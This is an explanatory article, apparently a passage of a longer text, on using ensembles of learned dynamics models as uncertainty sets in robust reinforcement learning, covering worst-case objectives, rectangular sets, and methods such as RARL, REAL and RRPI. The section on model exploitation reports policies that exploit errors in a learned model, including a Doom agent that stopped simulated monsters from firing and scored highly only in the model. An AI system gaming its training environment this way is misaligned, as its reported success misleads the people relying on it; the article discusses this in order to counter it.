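# Ensembles of learned dynamics models as uncertainty sets in robust reinforcement learning

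## Training a policy in a model that differs from the real system

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a reward signal which action to take in each situation. It can learn by acting in the real system, or it can fit a model of that system to recorded data and practise in the model. Practising in a model takes few resources and doesn't damage the real system, but no learned model is exactly right, and a program that does well in the model may do badly in the system. One remedy is to train several models on the same data, treat them as the set of ways the system might behave, and look for a way of acting that still works in the bad cases in that set. The models together are called an ensemble, and each one is a member.

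### Policies, returns and learned dynamics

The usual formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) build it from a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the transition dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after an action in a state. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), indicates roughly how far ahead rewards still count. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

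Anyone who knows the dynamics can compute the best policy with the Bellman recursion. The value of an action in a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, assuming the best actions from there on. One starts with any guess at the values, applies this rule (a "backup") to every state and action, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on the true values. In large problems, a table of values would be too big, so a neural network called the critic estimates them.

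When the dynamics are unknown, a program can learn them. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) describes the standard method for offline reinforcement learning, in which the program has a fixed dataset and no further contact with the system. A neural network takes in a state and an action and outputs a probability distribution over next states. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible, and the result is the nominal model. In the last step, nominal training, the program uses this model to simulate sequences of states, actions and rewards, known as rollouts, and improves the policy on them as if the model were correct.

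### How a policy exploits one model's errors

In nominal training, the optimiser steers the policy towards actions the model overrates and away from those it underrates. The trained policy therefore tends to rely on model errors that inflate its predicted return, a failure usually called model exploitation.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent on a task from the video game Doom entirely inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. Monsters shoot fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that in early runs the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing during some rollouts. When the network's randomness was almost turned off, the monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did. A policy trained in that model scored the maximum of 2,100 most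 of the time, but did worse than random play in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions noisier. In the conference version of the work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), an agent trained in a noisier model averaged 918 steps there and 1,092 in the real game, well above the 750 that the task required. The added noise lowered the agent's score in the model but produced a better policy for the real game. With too much noise, the agent learned nothing. Noise also makes the model harder everywhere, not only where it is likely to be wrong.

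In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) call a model exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower under the true dynamics. They prove that, for finite sets of states and actions, such a reversal nearly always exists when the policies being compared can vary continuously. The only exceptions are models that order all policies exactly as the true dynamics do and cases where all policies score the same. Reversals still occur when the comparison is restricted to near-optimal policies.

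When a model ranks two policies in the wrong order, the size of the reversal is limited by the model's error in estimating each policy's return. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the model's probability for any event and the true probability. The model's estimate of each policy's return is then off by at most about δ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.001, this limit is 0.1 on returns of at most 10 when γ is 0.9, but 10 on returns of at most 100 when γ is 0.99. Actual reversals may be much smaller than the limit allows, but a model that is safe for short plans may still be unsafe for long ones.

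### Estimation error and deployment shift

Model mismatch is any difference between the dynamics used in training and those met in deployment. It has two sources, which call for different remedies. Estimation error arises when a program learns a fixed system's dynamics from limited data. Deployment shift arises when the deployed system differs from the one that produced the data. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of each, both with a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg.

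In their test of estimation error, a dynamics model trained on data from a single, fully trained walking policy predicted that another policy would walk steadily. In the simulator that served as ground truth, the robot collapsed immediately. The prediction failed because the data covered too few of the situations that the new policy would bring about, not because the robot had changed. Wider coverage improved the results of training in the model. With the budget fixed at 40,000 transitions, the normalised return was 0.15 with data from one policy and 0.42 with data from 50. With the full pool of 320 policies, it was 0.90.

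The original policy had trained in simulation with loads of at most 3 kg. On the real robot, it failed all five trials with a 15 kg load on the torso, about 80% of the robot's own weight, and all five on a plastic sheet coated with oil. Dai and colleagues then collected about 30 minutes of data under each new condition, updated the dynamics model and retrained the policy inside it. The success rate rose to 80% with the load and 100% on the oil. Five trials is a small sample, but the improvement is large.

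They also show that the model's error on the deployed system is at most the sum of a pre-training term and a shift term. The pre-training term is the distance between the learned model and the average dynamics of the simulated systems it learned from. The shift term is the part of the later change in dynamics that the model update failed to capture. Without an update, the shift term is the whole change. More data from the unloaded robot would shrink the pre-training term but not the shift term.

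An ensemble trained on the unloaded robot is in the same position. Its members can differ where the data do not determine the dynamics, and these differences indicate estimation error. The data include no examples of the robot carrying a 15 kg load, so any member that behaves like the loaded robot does so by chance.

### The robust objective and its backup

The robust version of the problem replaces the single model with an uncertainty set U, a collection of dynamics against which the policy has to hold up (some papers write "ambiguity set"). Writing J(π, P) for the expected return of policy π under dynamics P, the objective is

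max over π of [ min over P in U of J(π, P) ]

The inner minimum is the policy's worst-case return over U. If U contains the true dynamics, the policy's true expected return is at least this value, whatever the kind of mismatch. Otherwise, this lower bound is not guaranteed. Coverage refers to whether U contains the true dynamics, or at least dynamics that are as bad for the policy.

El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) motivated the approach by noting that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that estimates of those probabilities are often far from accurate. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, add that the environment may change over time. The mathematics is the same for estimation error and for a changing environment, so it is easy to build an uncertainty set for one and assume it also protects against the other.

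Computing the objective is hard in general. Suppose that one unknown friction coefficient governs every step a robot takes. The worst coefficient for this step may not be the worst for the next, so the value of the next state depends on a choice already made here, and the Bellman recursion, which needs one fixed number for each next state, breaks down. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, note that the problem with general uncertainty sets is intractable. A rectangular set removes the difficulty by letting an imagined adversary choose the dynamics separately for every state and action. The large minimisation then splits into many small ones, and the recursion returns in a robust form:

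Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of the expected value of V(s′) when s′ follows p

Here r(s, a) is the reward, U(s, a) is the set of allowed next-state distributions for that state and action, and V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state. The minimum is the only change from the ordinary backup.

Wang and Zou use an uncertainty set in which the adversary may replace a fraction R of the nominal probability with any distribution. The adversary minimizes the expected value by putting that fraction on the state with the lowest value. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, the nominal model gives an expected next value of 15, and the worst state has value 0. The ordinary backup gives 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5. With R at 0.2, the expected next value falls to 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 = 12, and the robust backup gives 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8.

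Iyengar (2005), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the main results of ordinary dynamic programming carry over under rectangularity. Chen and colleagues explain that the robust backup also shrinks errors by the factor γ on each pass, so repeating it converges to a unique solution, and that some deterministic policy is optimal from every state. However, rectangularity lets the adversary combine dynamics that no single real system would show, which can make the policy overly cautious.

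### From an adversary that pushes to one that picks the dynamics

Wang and Zou credit Iyengar with observing that a robust Markov decision process is equivalent to a zero-sum game between the agent and nature. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), turned this game into a training method for neural networks, using a formulation from Morimoto and Doya (2005). Its premise was that a modelling error acts like an extra force. For instance, higher friction than expected resembles a push at the point of contact against the direction of motion.

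RARL trains two policies in a simulator. At every step, the protagonist moves the robot's joints and the adversary applies forces at points the designer has chosen, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. The protagonist trains for some iterations while the adversary stays fixed, then they switch roles, and the cycle repeats. The designer controls how severe the bad cases are by setting the adversary's maximum force. Pinto and colleagues liken this to CVaR, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. The earlier method EPOpt had targeted CVaR by varying physical parameters directly.

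*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL) compares 50 policies per task, trained from different random starts, with policies from the same optimiser without an adversary. When the robot's mass or the friction changed at test time, the RARL policies kept much more of their reward. Even in the unchanged simulator, the best RARL policy scored higher on two tasks (5,444 against 5,093 for a simulated cheetah, 5,854 against 5,418 for a walker), tied on the simplest task and scored slightly lower on the other two. These tests cover only deployment shift, because the training simulator was exact, not learned from data. The method can also be unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that the adversary can converge faster than the protagonist and then produce overly aggressive disturbances.

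A force at the foot can imitate only some changes in dynamics, and the designer sets its limit without reference to any dataset. Both of these change when the adversary chooses the dynamics directly. In the formulation of Rigter and colleagues, the learned model itself is the adversary, with no separate adversary policy, and its "action" is the next state and reward that follow the agent's move. The data constrain the model, which must stay close to the best-fitting one on average over the recorded states and actions. Where there are no data, the constraint does not limit how harmful the model's predictions can be.

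This makes training more pessimistic where estimation error is likely to be large. It adds little pessimism in situations that the data cover well, even though a heavy payload changes the dynamics there too.

In the simplest version that uses an ensemble, the adversary picks one model from a short list. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, argue that a finite list can miss the worst dynamics, which may lie between the models on it.

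### Three models and two actions

A small example shows the effect of the choice of objective. Three models, A, B and C, fit the same data about equally well. The agent chooses once between a safe action and a risky one, and each model predicts the return from each action.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Risky | 10 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

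Nominal training in model A selects the risky action, which has a predicted return of 10. Averaging over the three models also favors the risky action, with a mean return of 7 compared with 6 for the safe action, because its high returns in A and B outweigh its low return in C. The worst-case objective favors the safe action, whose lowest return is 6, compared with 2 for the risky action. Choosing between the two actions at random does not improve the worst case, because each 0.1 increase in the probability of the risky action lowers the expected return in C by 0.4.

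The safe action returns 4 more than the risky one if the real system behaves like C, and 4 less if it behaves like A. The guaranteed minimum of 6 holds only if the real system behaves like one of the three models. If a payload cut the safe action's return to 1, the real system would match none of them, but the minimum over A, B and C would still be 6.

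## How an ensemble of learned models defines a set of possible dynamics

In practice, models like A, B and C above are neural networks, and how a designer trains them determines how and where they differ. The uncertainty set also depends on whether the designer lets the adversary pick one network for a whole episode, blend the networks, or switch between them at every step. The same networks can give very different worst cases under these rules.

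### Training the members

Most ensembles of learned dynamics models follow the design in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018). The paper's method is called PETS, for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling". Each member of the ensemble is a neural network that predicts a Gaussian distribution over next states, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each state variable. Many later versions predict the reward in the same way.

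Making the recorded transitions as probable as possible means minimising a loss called the negative log-likelihood. For one state variable, and leaving out constants, a transition to the next state s′ contributes

(s′ − μ)² / σ² + log σ²

The first term penalises errors, but less when the predicted variance is large. The second term penalises large variances. If the predicted mean is off by 2, the loss is 4 with a variance of 1, about 2.4 with a variance of 4, and about 3.0 with a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the variance is 4, the square of the error. Over many similar transitions, the network therefore learns to output its typical squared error as the variance.

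One such network is a nominal model. To get an ensemble, the designer trains the same architecture several times and varies each run. With random initialisation, each network starts from its own random weights and learns a somewhat different function that fits the data about equally well. With bootstrapping, each network also gets its own dataset, made by drawing N transitions with replacement from the N recorded ones. Some transitions appear several times, and about 37% are left out.

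Chua and colleagues trained each ensemble member on a bootstrap sample of the data and found five members sufficient in all their experiments. In *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2023), the members differ only in their initial weights. In *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022), they also differ in their mini-batches, the small random groups of transitions used for each weight update.

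Many implementations then discard some of the networks. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) traces this habit to the 2019 method MBPO, which trains seven networks and keeps the five most accurate on held-out data. The paper points out that MBPO came with no justification for these numbers, though other researchers adopted them. MOPO, an offline successor, simulates with the best five but computes its uncertainty measure from all seven.

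Selecting networks using held-out transitions removes badly trained ones. But these transitions come from the same dataset as the training data, so they can't test how a network behaves in regions the dataset doesn't cover. A discarded network may have been the only one that predicted a fall there.

Other researchers had already used the components of PETS, ensembles and networks with Gaussian outputs, and Chua and colleagues claim novelty only for the combination. On a simulated running cheetah, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two leading methods that learn without a model. Ensembles of Gaussian networks did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, and single networks without a predicted variance did worst. However, PETS was not a robust method, because it chose actions by their average reward over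 simulated trajectories from all the members rather than by their reward under the worst member.

### Noise in the system and ignorance about it

A next state can be hard to predict because the system itself is random (aleatoric uncertainty), as when gusts of wind push a drone about, or because the dataset is too small to reveal how the system works (epistemic uncertainty). More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty, which is the source of estimation error.

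A single Gaussian network represents noise through its predicted variance, but has no way to express ignorance. An ensemble can represent both. If all members count equally, the variance of the combined prediction for one state variable splits into two parts:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

Suppose two models in an ensemble both predict a mean of 10 with a variance of 9. The total variance of their combined prediction is 9, all of it due to noise. If they instead predict 7 and 13 with no variance, the total is again 9, but all of it is due to ignorance. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), cautious offline methods need only the part due to ignorance, and in practice they use bootstrapped ensembles to isolate it.

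The split also limits what an adversary can do. An adversary that selects a member chooses the distribution of the next state, but the state is still drawn at random from that distribution. If the adversary could choose the next state itself, the policy would have to prepare for the worst possible gust at every moment, even if the data showed that such gusts were rare.

The separation between ignorance and noise is imperfect. *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) measures ignorance by adding the variance of the members' predicted variances to the variance of their means, because members can also disagree about how noisy the system is. It advises against comparing the networks' weights, since networks with different weights can make the same predictions. A network's predicted variance can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data, as Chua and colleagues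 warn, so the noise estimate is least reliable where ignorance is greatest.

### Where the members agree and where they spread

The training loss is computed only on recorded transitions. Where there are many of them, it pulls every ensemble member towards the same predictions. Elsewhere, very different functions have the same loss, and each network extrapolates differently. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) rely on this pattern in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*. They expect their uncertainty set to widen where data coverage is poor and to shrink almost to the nominal model where it is good.

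If a region holds n similar transitions with noise of standard deviation 1, bootstrapping makes the average next state vary between resampled datasets by roughly 1/√n, which is 0.5 for 4 transitions and 0.05 for 400. If the region holds no transitions, resampling has no direct effect there, and the spread comes from how the different networks extrapolate.

The spread therefore depends partly on choices unrelated to the real system. Members usually share one architecture, and if it smooths over sudden changes, such as a foot striking the ground, they may all make the same error and show little spread there. Regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, tends to pull the members towards similar smooth functions, so it can narrow the ensemble without any new data. Training from five different random seeds would also give a different set.

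For these reasons, the range of the members' predictions is not a confidence interval with a known probability of containing the truth. Luo and Ma call obtaining a model with well-calibrated uncertainty "a challenging open question", particularly when the deployed system differs from the training data. They use an ensemble as a heuristic.

The models in an ensemble can agree even when no training data are nearby. Lu and colleagues found that disagreement identified large prediction errors better than it identified distance from the dataset. Some confident predictions far from the data were accurate, which may help a policy generalise. But a network can also map a distant input to nearly the same internal representation as a familiar one, so its output doesn't indicate that the input is unusual.

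### Measuring disagreement

Several formulas reduce the members' predictions for one state and action to a single number. The table applies five of them to three members' predictions of one state variable, which have means of 9, 10 and 14 and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2. M is the number of members, μ̄ is the average of their means, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is.

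| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared distance from the ensemble mean | (1/M) Σᵢ ‖μᵢ − μ̄‖² | 4.67 |
| Largest pairwise difference | maxᵢⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ | 5 |
| Ensemble variance | (1/M) Σᵢ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ̄² | 6.67 |
| Largest predicted noise | maxᵢ ‖σᵢ‖ | 2 |
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | H(equal mixture of members) − (1/M) Σᵢ H(member i) | 0.48 |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the mean squared distance to measure disagreement between ensemble members. Ensemble variance adds the average predicted noise, here 2, to the mean squared distance, here 4.67. The largest pairwise difference is a common cautious choice. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this measure to predicted rewards, on the explicit assumption that members differ where the data contain too little information.

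*MOPO* (2020) uses the largest predicted noise and presents it as capturing ignorance as well. But the largest predicted noise does not measure disagreement, since it would still be 2 if all three members had a mean of 10.

Kim and colleagues use the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which they can compute for Gaussians without sampling. It measures how little the members' distributions overlap, so it is zero when the members are identical and never exceeds log 3, about 1.1, for three equally noisy members. Once the distributions barely overlap, moving them further apart hardly changes the divergence.

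Lu and colleagues tested how well measures of an ensemble's uncertainty track its real prediction errors. On datasets collected by other policies in the cheetah task, the standard deviation of the ensemble had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the model's squared error. The correlation fell to 0.61 on rollouts from policies that had learned to exploit the model. In a one-legged hopping task, it was 0.79 in both tests. The largest pairwise difference did slightly worse in the cheetah task, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.58. Two measures based on the members' full probability distributions barely correlated with the error in the first cheetah test, at 0.13 and 0.03.

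The fall to 0.61 matters because a policy in training produces this kind of rollout. Even a perfect rank correlation would show only that errors are larger where the members disagree more. Halving every disagreement would leave the correlation unchanged, so it can't show that the range of the members' predictions includes the true next state.

The number of members also matters. If their predictions followed a normal distribution, the expected largest difference between any two would be about 2.3 standard deviations with five members and 3.1 with ten, even with the same data. Similarly, adding a member to a fixed list can lower a policy's worst-case return but never raise it. When Lu and colleagues tuned the number of members for each of twelve benchmark datasets, the selected number ranged from 6 to 13.

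All these measures compare predictions, not returns. The members' predictions of where a dropped tool lands may differ by a metre without affecting the reward. If they differ by a centimetre about where a foot lands at the edge of a step, that may decide whether the robot falls. A worst-case objective avoids this problem because it ranks the members by the value of the outcomes they predict. It needs no disagreement score, but it needs a rule for how the adversary may use the members.

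### Three sets from one ensemble

Let P₁, …, P_M be the transition dynamics of the members. They can stand for at least three uncertainty sets.

**A fixed list.** The set is {P₁, …, P_M}. The adversary picks one member before the episode starts, and that member governs every step.

A **mixture set** contains every average w₁P₁ + … + w_M P_M whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The adversary chooses the weights once, and at each step the next state comes from member i with probability wᵢ.

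In a rectangular set, the adversary chooses an ensemble member separately for every state and action. With five members and 100 state-action pairs, it can assemble up to 5¹⁰⁰ different systems, or nearly 10⁷⁰. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the set of these systems as the smallest rectangular set that contains the original members.

In the mixture set, a member is drawn at random at each step. If one member were drawn for the whole episode, the expected return would be a weighted average of the members' returns. That average can't be lower than the lowest of them, so the worst case would be the same as for the fixed list. PETS includes both schemes with equal weights. One variant uses the same member throughout a simulated trajectory, which suits a system whose dynamics do not change, and the other draws a new member at every step.

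In the rectangular set, the worst case is the same whether the adversary must use the same member each time the system returns to a state and action or may switch between visits. Grand-Clément shows this, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), an earlier survey, traces the result to Iyengar. One can therefore think of the rectangular set as letting the member change at every step.

A robot taking two steps on a wet floor shows how the sets differ. Member A predicts that the robot will slip on the first step and then recover. Member B predicts that the robot will not slip, but that it would fall after a slip. A fall reduces the return by 10, and nothing else affects the return.

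With the fixed list, the worst-case return is 0 because neither member predicts a fall. In a mixture with weight w on A, the robot slips with probability w and then falls with probability 1 − w. The chance of a fall is therefore w(1 − w), which is at most 1/4, so the worst-case return is −2.5. With the rectangular set, the adversary uses A for the first step and B for the second, so the robot is certain to fall and the worst-case return is −10.

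Here, an equal mixture of two harmless models is harmful, which illustrates Kim and Sreenath's objection that the worst dynamics may lie between the models on a list.

### The cost of letting the member change

Rectangularity can cause excess caution. Suppose a policy collects two rewards, which are 1 and then 5 under member A, and 5 and then 1 under member B. The total is 6 under either member, so the fixed-member worst case is 6. An adversary that may switch members uses A for the first reward and B for the second, so the step-by-step worst case is 1 + 1 = 2.

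This can change which policy training selects. Suppose a cautious alternative earns 2 at each of the two steps under both members, for a total of 4. Training against the rectangular set selects it because the other policy's worst-case total is 2. Yet if either member is right, the cautious policy gives up a third of the available return. The gap between the two worst cases also grows with the number of steps. If the two patterns alternate for 100 steps without discounting, the fixed-member worst case is 300 and the step-by-step worst case is 100.

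A designer who takes the minimum over the ensemble inside every Bellman backup is solving the rectangular problem, even if they regard five networks as five candidate systems. Grand-Clément explains that the robust Bellman backup takes its minimum separately at each state and action, so its result depends only on the rectangular extension of the set. Lin and colleagues use a backup of this kind, taking the ensemble member with the lowest one-step target each time.

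The fixed list has difficulties of its own, as an example from Grand-Clément shows. A machine has two buttons, one that gives a reward of 1 on the next step and one that gives nothing, and it then resets. The left button gives the reward under member A, and the right button does under member B. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that knew which button gave the reward would get a discounted return of 4.74.

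The best worst-case expected return for a policy that sees only the current state is 2.37, which it gets by pressing buttons at random. A policy with memory can get 4.29 by pressing a random button once, observing the result, and then keeping to the button that gives a reward. With the rectangular set, the adversary can use B for the left button and A for the right. Neither button then gives a reward, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0.

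The best policy for a fixed list of models may therefore need to remember the past. Grand-Clément reports that finding this policy is NP-hard in general, even with two models, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Checking a given policy against five networks is still easy.

One compromise is to make the adversary choose one member per state and apply it to all the actions there, which would prevent it from disabling both buttons. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) also discusses sets in which all transition probabilities are mixtures of underlying factors, and the adversary chooses each factor independently. Shared factors link the dynamics of different states, so the adversary has less freedom to combine the worst parts of unrelated models.

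Still, the rectangular set has a benefit besides easier computation. A network can be right in one region and wrong in another, so the real robot might slip on the wet floor as A predicts and then fall as B predicts. The robot's dynamics are fixed but match neither network everywhere, and of the three sets, only the rectangular one contains them. Some of its extra pessimism therefore comes from covering estimation error better.

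The acceptable degree of pessimism depends on the task, and losing some reward may be acceptable when a single safety violation counts as a failure. Luo and Ma treat the members' mean predictions as the set of possible next states, and require the policy to stay within a region certified as safe whichever of them occurs. This treats the ensemble as a rectangular uncertainty set, because a different member may be the dangerous one at each step. Their method learned four pendulum and cart-pole tasks with no safety violations during training, whereas all four comparison methods had many. However, those tasks have only two to four state variables, and Luo and Ma don't claim a formal guarantee.

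### Ensembles of networks and ensembles of simulators

"Ensemble" can also mean a group of simulators with different physical parameters, like the one EPOpt trained on. These simulators might share the same equations of motion but differ in mass or friction. The designer chooses the range of these parameters, whereas the spread of a learned ensemble comes from the data and the training procedure.

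| | Learned networks | Simulators with varied parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the differences | Random weights, resampled data | Parameter values set by the designer |
| Where members agree | Mostly where data are dense | Where the varied parameters have little effect |
| Effect of more data | Usually narrows the spread | None, unless the designer updates the range |
| Mismatch they mainly represent | Estimation error | Deployment shift in the varied parameters |
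| Errors all members may share | Biases of the architecture and dataset | Physics missing from the equations |

Simulators of the 19 kg walking robot with total masses from 19 kg (unloaded) to 34 kg (with its 15 kg load) would predict different motions during ordinary walking, because mass affects every step. Networks trained on the unloaded robot would make largely similar predictions for ordinary walking. Widening a learned ensemble to cover such changes in mass requires an additional method, such as training with the UDUC loss, which pushes the members apart.

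The best rule for the adversary can differ too. A robot's mass usually stays the same during an episode, so when the simulators differ in mass, it is often natural to make the adversary keep one simulator for the whole episode. A rectangular set would let the adversary make the robot heavy when it lifts a leg and light when it needs to resist a push. Friction is less clear, since a floor can be dry in one place and oily in another.

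A mixture of simulators with different masses may also fail to reproduce the dynamics of the masses in between. Under a force of 60 newtons, a 10 kg object accelerates at 6 m/s² and a 30 kg object at 2 m/s². An equal mixture of the two gives either 6 or 2 at random on each step, for an average of 4, whereas a 20 kg object always accelerates at 3 m/s². To include intermediate masses, the designer has to run the simulator at those masses.

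## Training against the worst member of the ensemble

The simplest adversary with an ensemble picks, at each step, the member whose prediction is worst for the policy. It needs no extra models and adds only a few lines to an ordinary training program. Identifying the worst member is hard because the harm done by a next state depends on everything that follows it. Most versions use the critic to estimate that harm.

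### One training step

Training starts with a fitted ensemble, a policy and a critic. The program then repeats these steps for many states, some from the dataset and some from earlier simulation:

1. The policy chooses an action a in state s.
2. Each member predicts a reward and a next state.
3. The critic estimates the value of each predicted next state. The reward plus γ times this value gives one target per member.
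4. The program keeps the lowest target and moves the critic's estimate for s and a towards it.
5. The policy shifts towards the actions that the critic now rates highest, and the rollout continues from the selected member's next state.

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the critic values the three predicted next states at 12, 11 and 4. The targets are then 11.8, 10.9 and 4.6. Their average is 9.1, but the adversary picks the lowest, 4.6. Later backups pass this low value to the states that lead to s, so the policy learns to avoid the action the models disagree about before it reaches s.

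Because members predict distributions, step 3 should compare expected values. A program that instead draws one next state from each member and keeps the lowest target also favors unlucky draws. Suppose five members are identical, and noise in the system gives the next state's value a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the five draws will on average be about 1.16 below the mean. Averaging 25 draws per member reduces this error to about 0.23.

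### REAL: an adversary that learns which member to pick

*Robust Ensemble Adversarial Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, He and Oliehoek, 2022) introduces REAL, which trains a second policy as the adversary. The adversary takes the current state and the agent's action as input and selects the ensemble member that will supply the next state. It learns by trial and error to lower the agent's return, so its choices can account for consequences many steps ahead. REAL is an online method that repeatedly collects new data from the real environment, refits an ensemble of three networks, and trains both policies in simulation.

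The greedy adversary always uses its learned choice. The ε-random adversary picks a member at random with probability ε and otherwise uses its learned choice. Foffano and colleagues added the randomness so that the adversary would explore, but it also changes what the agent trains for. If the adversary has correctly identified the worst member, the expected one-step target is

(1 − ε) × lowest target + ε × average target

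The agent faces the full worst case when ε is 0 and a random member when ε is 1. Randomness also makes long runs of the adversary's preferred choices less likely. With three members and ε at 0.3, the adversary's preferred member is used on 80% of steps, so ten consecutive steps all follow the adversary's preference only about 11% of the time.

One of the three test tasks, Frozen Lake, is small enough to inspect. An agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with holes in it. In one square beside a hole, an attempt to move down succeeds with probability 0.6, leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.2, and drops it into the hole with probability 0.2. After 900 samples, the three members estimated the probability of falling into the hole at 0.98, 0.97 and 0.91. The adversary had correctly learned to prefer the member with the 0.98 estimate, but all three estimates were too high by more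 than 0.7 and differed from each other by at most 0.07. Here the shared error made the agent too cautious. If all three members had missed the hole, the agent could not have learned to avoid it from any of them. Average returns on this task were similar for every version of REAL.

On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, greedy REAL did much better than a baseline that simulated with the average of the three members' predictions. On Pendulum it learned slightly faster at first but ended with about the same return. Foffano and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes only from the adversary, but their comparison of greedy and ε-random versions on Cartpole gives reason to doubt this. The greedy version led early on, but all versions ended with about the same return, even the one with ε at 0.9. In that version, the adversary's preferred member is used on only 40%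 of steps, compared with 33% under a purely random choice.

Some of the advantage may therefore come from simulating with individual members instead of an averaged prediction. If one network predicts that the pole falls left and another that it falls right, their average is an upright pole. A baseline that used a random member at each step would separate this effect from the effect of choosing the worst member.

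### PLR-PVL: picking the model with the largest positive value loss

*Robust Offline Learning via Adversarial World Models* (Berdica et al., 2024) borrows its selection rule from unsupervised environment design, a field in which one program generates training levels for another. *No Regrets* (2024) reports that an adversary that minimises reward often produces levels nobody could solve. Many methods in the field therefore aim for high regret, the difference between the best achievable return in a level and the current policy's return. An unsolvable level has low regret, since even the best policy fails in it. PLR-PVL treats each learned world model as a level and prioritises those with high estimated regret.

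Nobody knows the best achievable return in a learned model, so the method uses a substitute called positive value loss. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, give the formula for a rollout of T steps in essentially this form:

(1/T) Σₜ max(0, Aₜ), where Aₜ = Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ and δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ)

Each δ measures how much better one step turned out than the critic predicted, and A adds up the δs from step t onwards, with a setting λ between 0 and 1 that discounts later ones. The maximum with 0 replaces negative values of A with 0, so positive value loss is high when the policy does better than the critic predicted.

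That is an odd target for an adversary. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) introduced the measure as an estimate of regret, but called it highly biased and noted that it samples levels optimistically for the current policy. Mead and colleagues add that the measure ignores worse-than-expected outcomes, which hard levels tend to produce. They acknowledge that it has worked well for choosing among randomly generated levels, but found that it performed poorly when a level generator optimised it directly.

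The version in *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust reinforcement learning methods, uses an ensemble of K generative models that differ only in their random seed. Each model simulates h steps from the same starting point, and the one with the largest positive value loss supplies the critic's target. When h is 1, this formula selects the highest target whenever any target exceeds the critic's current estimate, so it differs from a worst-case rule, although the library describes it as worst-case world model selection.

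The rule is harder to classify over longer rollouts. A rollout with surprises A of +3 and then −8 scores 1.5, while one with +1 and +1 scores 1, so the rule selects the rollout that ends badly. It favours models with large upward surprises, and whether those models are also harsh depends on the rest of the rollout.

### RRPI: the smallest target and a limit on policy changes

Robust Regularized Policy Iteration (RRPI), by Lin and colleagues, takes the minimum directly from the critic and restricts how far the policy can move in each round. The restriction uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. At every step the policy π pays a penalty of α log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)), where μ is a reference policy and α sets the strength. On average, this penalty equals α times the KL divergence of π from μ. RRPI uses the robust backup given earlier, but replaces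 the value of the best next action with

V(s′) = α log [ average of exp(Q(s′, a′)/α) over actions a′ drawn from μ ]

V lies between the average value under μ and the highest value. For two equally likely actions worth 10 and 6, V is 9.3 when α is 1 and 8.2 when α is 10. The corresponding best policy multiplies each action's probability under μ by exp(Q(s, a)/α) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This policy concentrates on the best action when α is small and stays close to μ when α is large.

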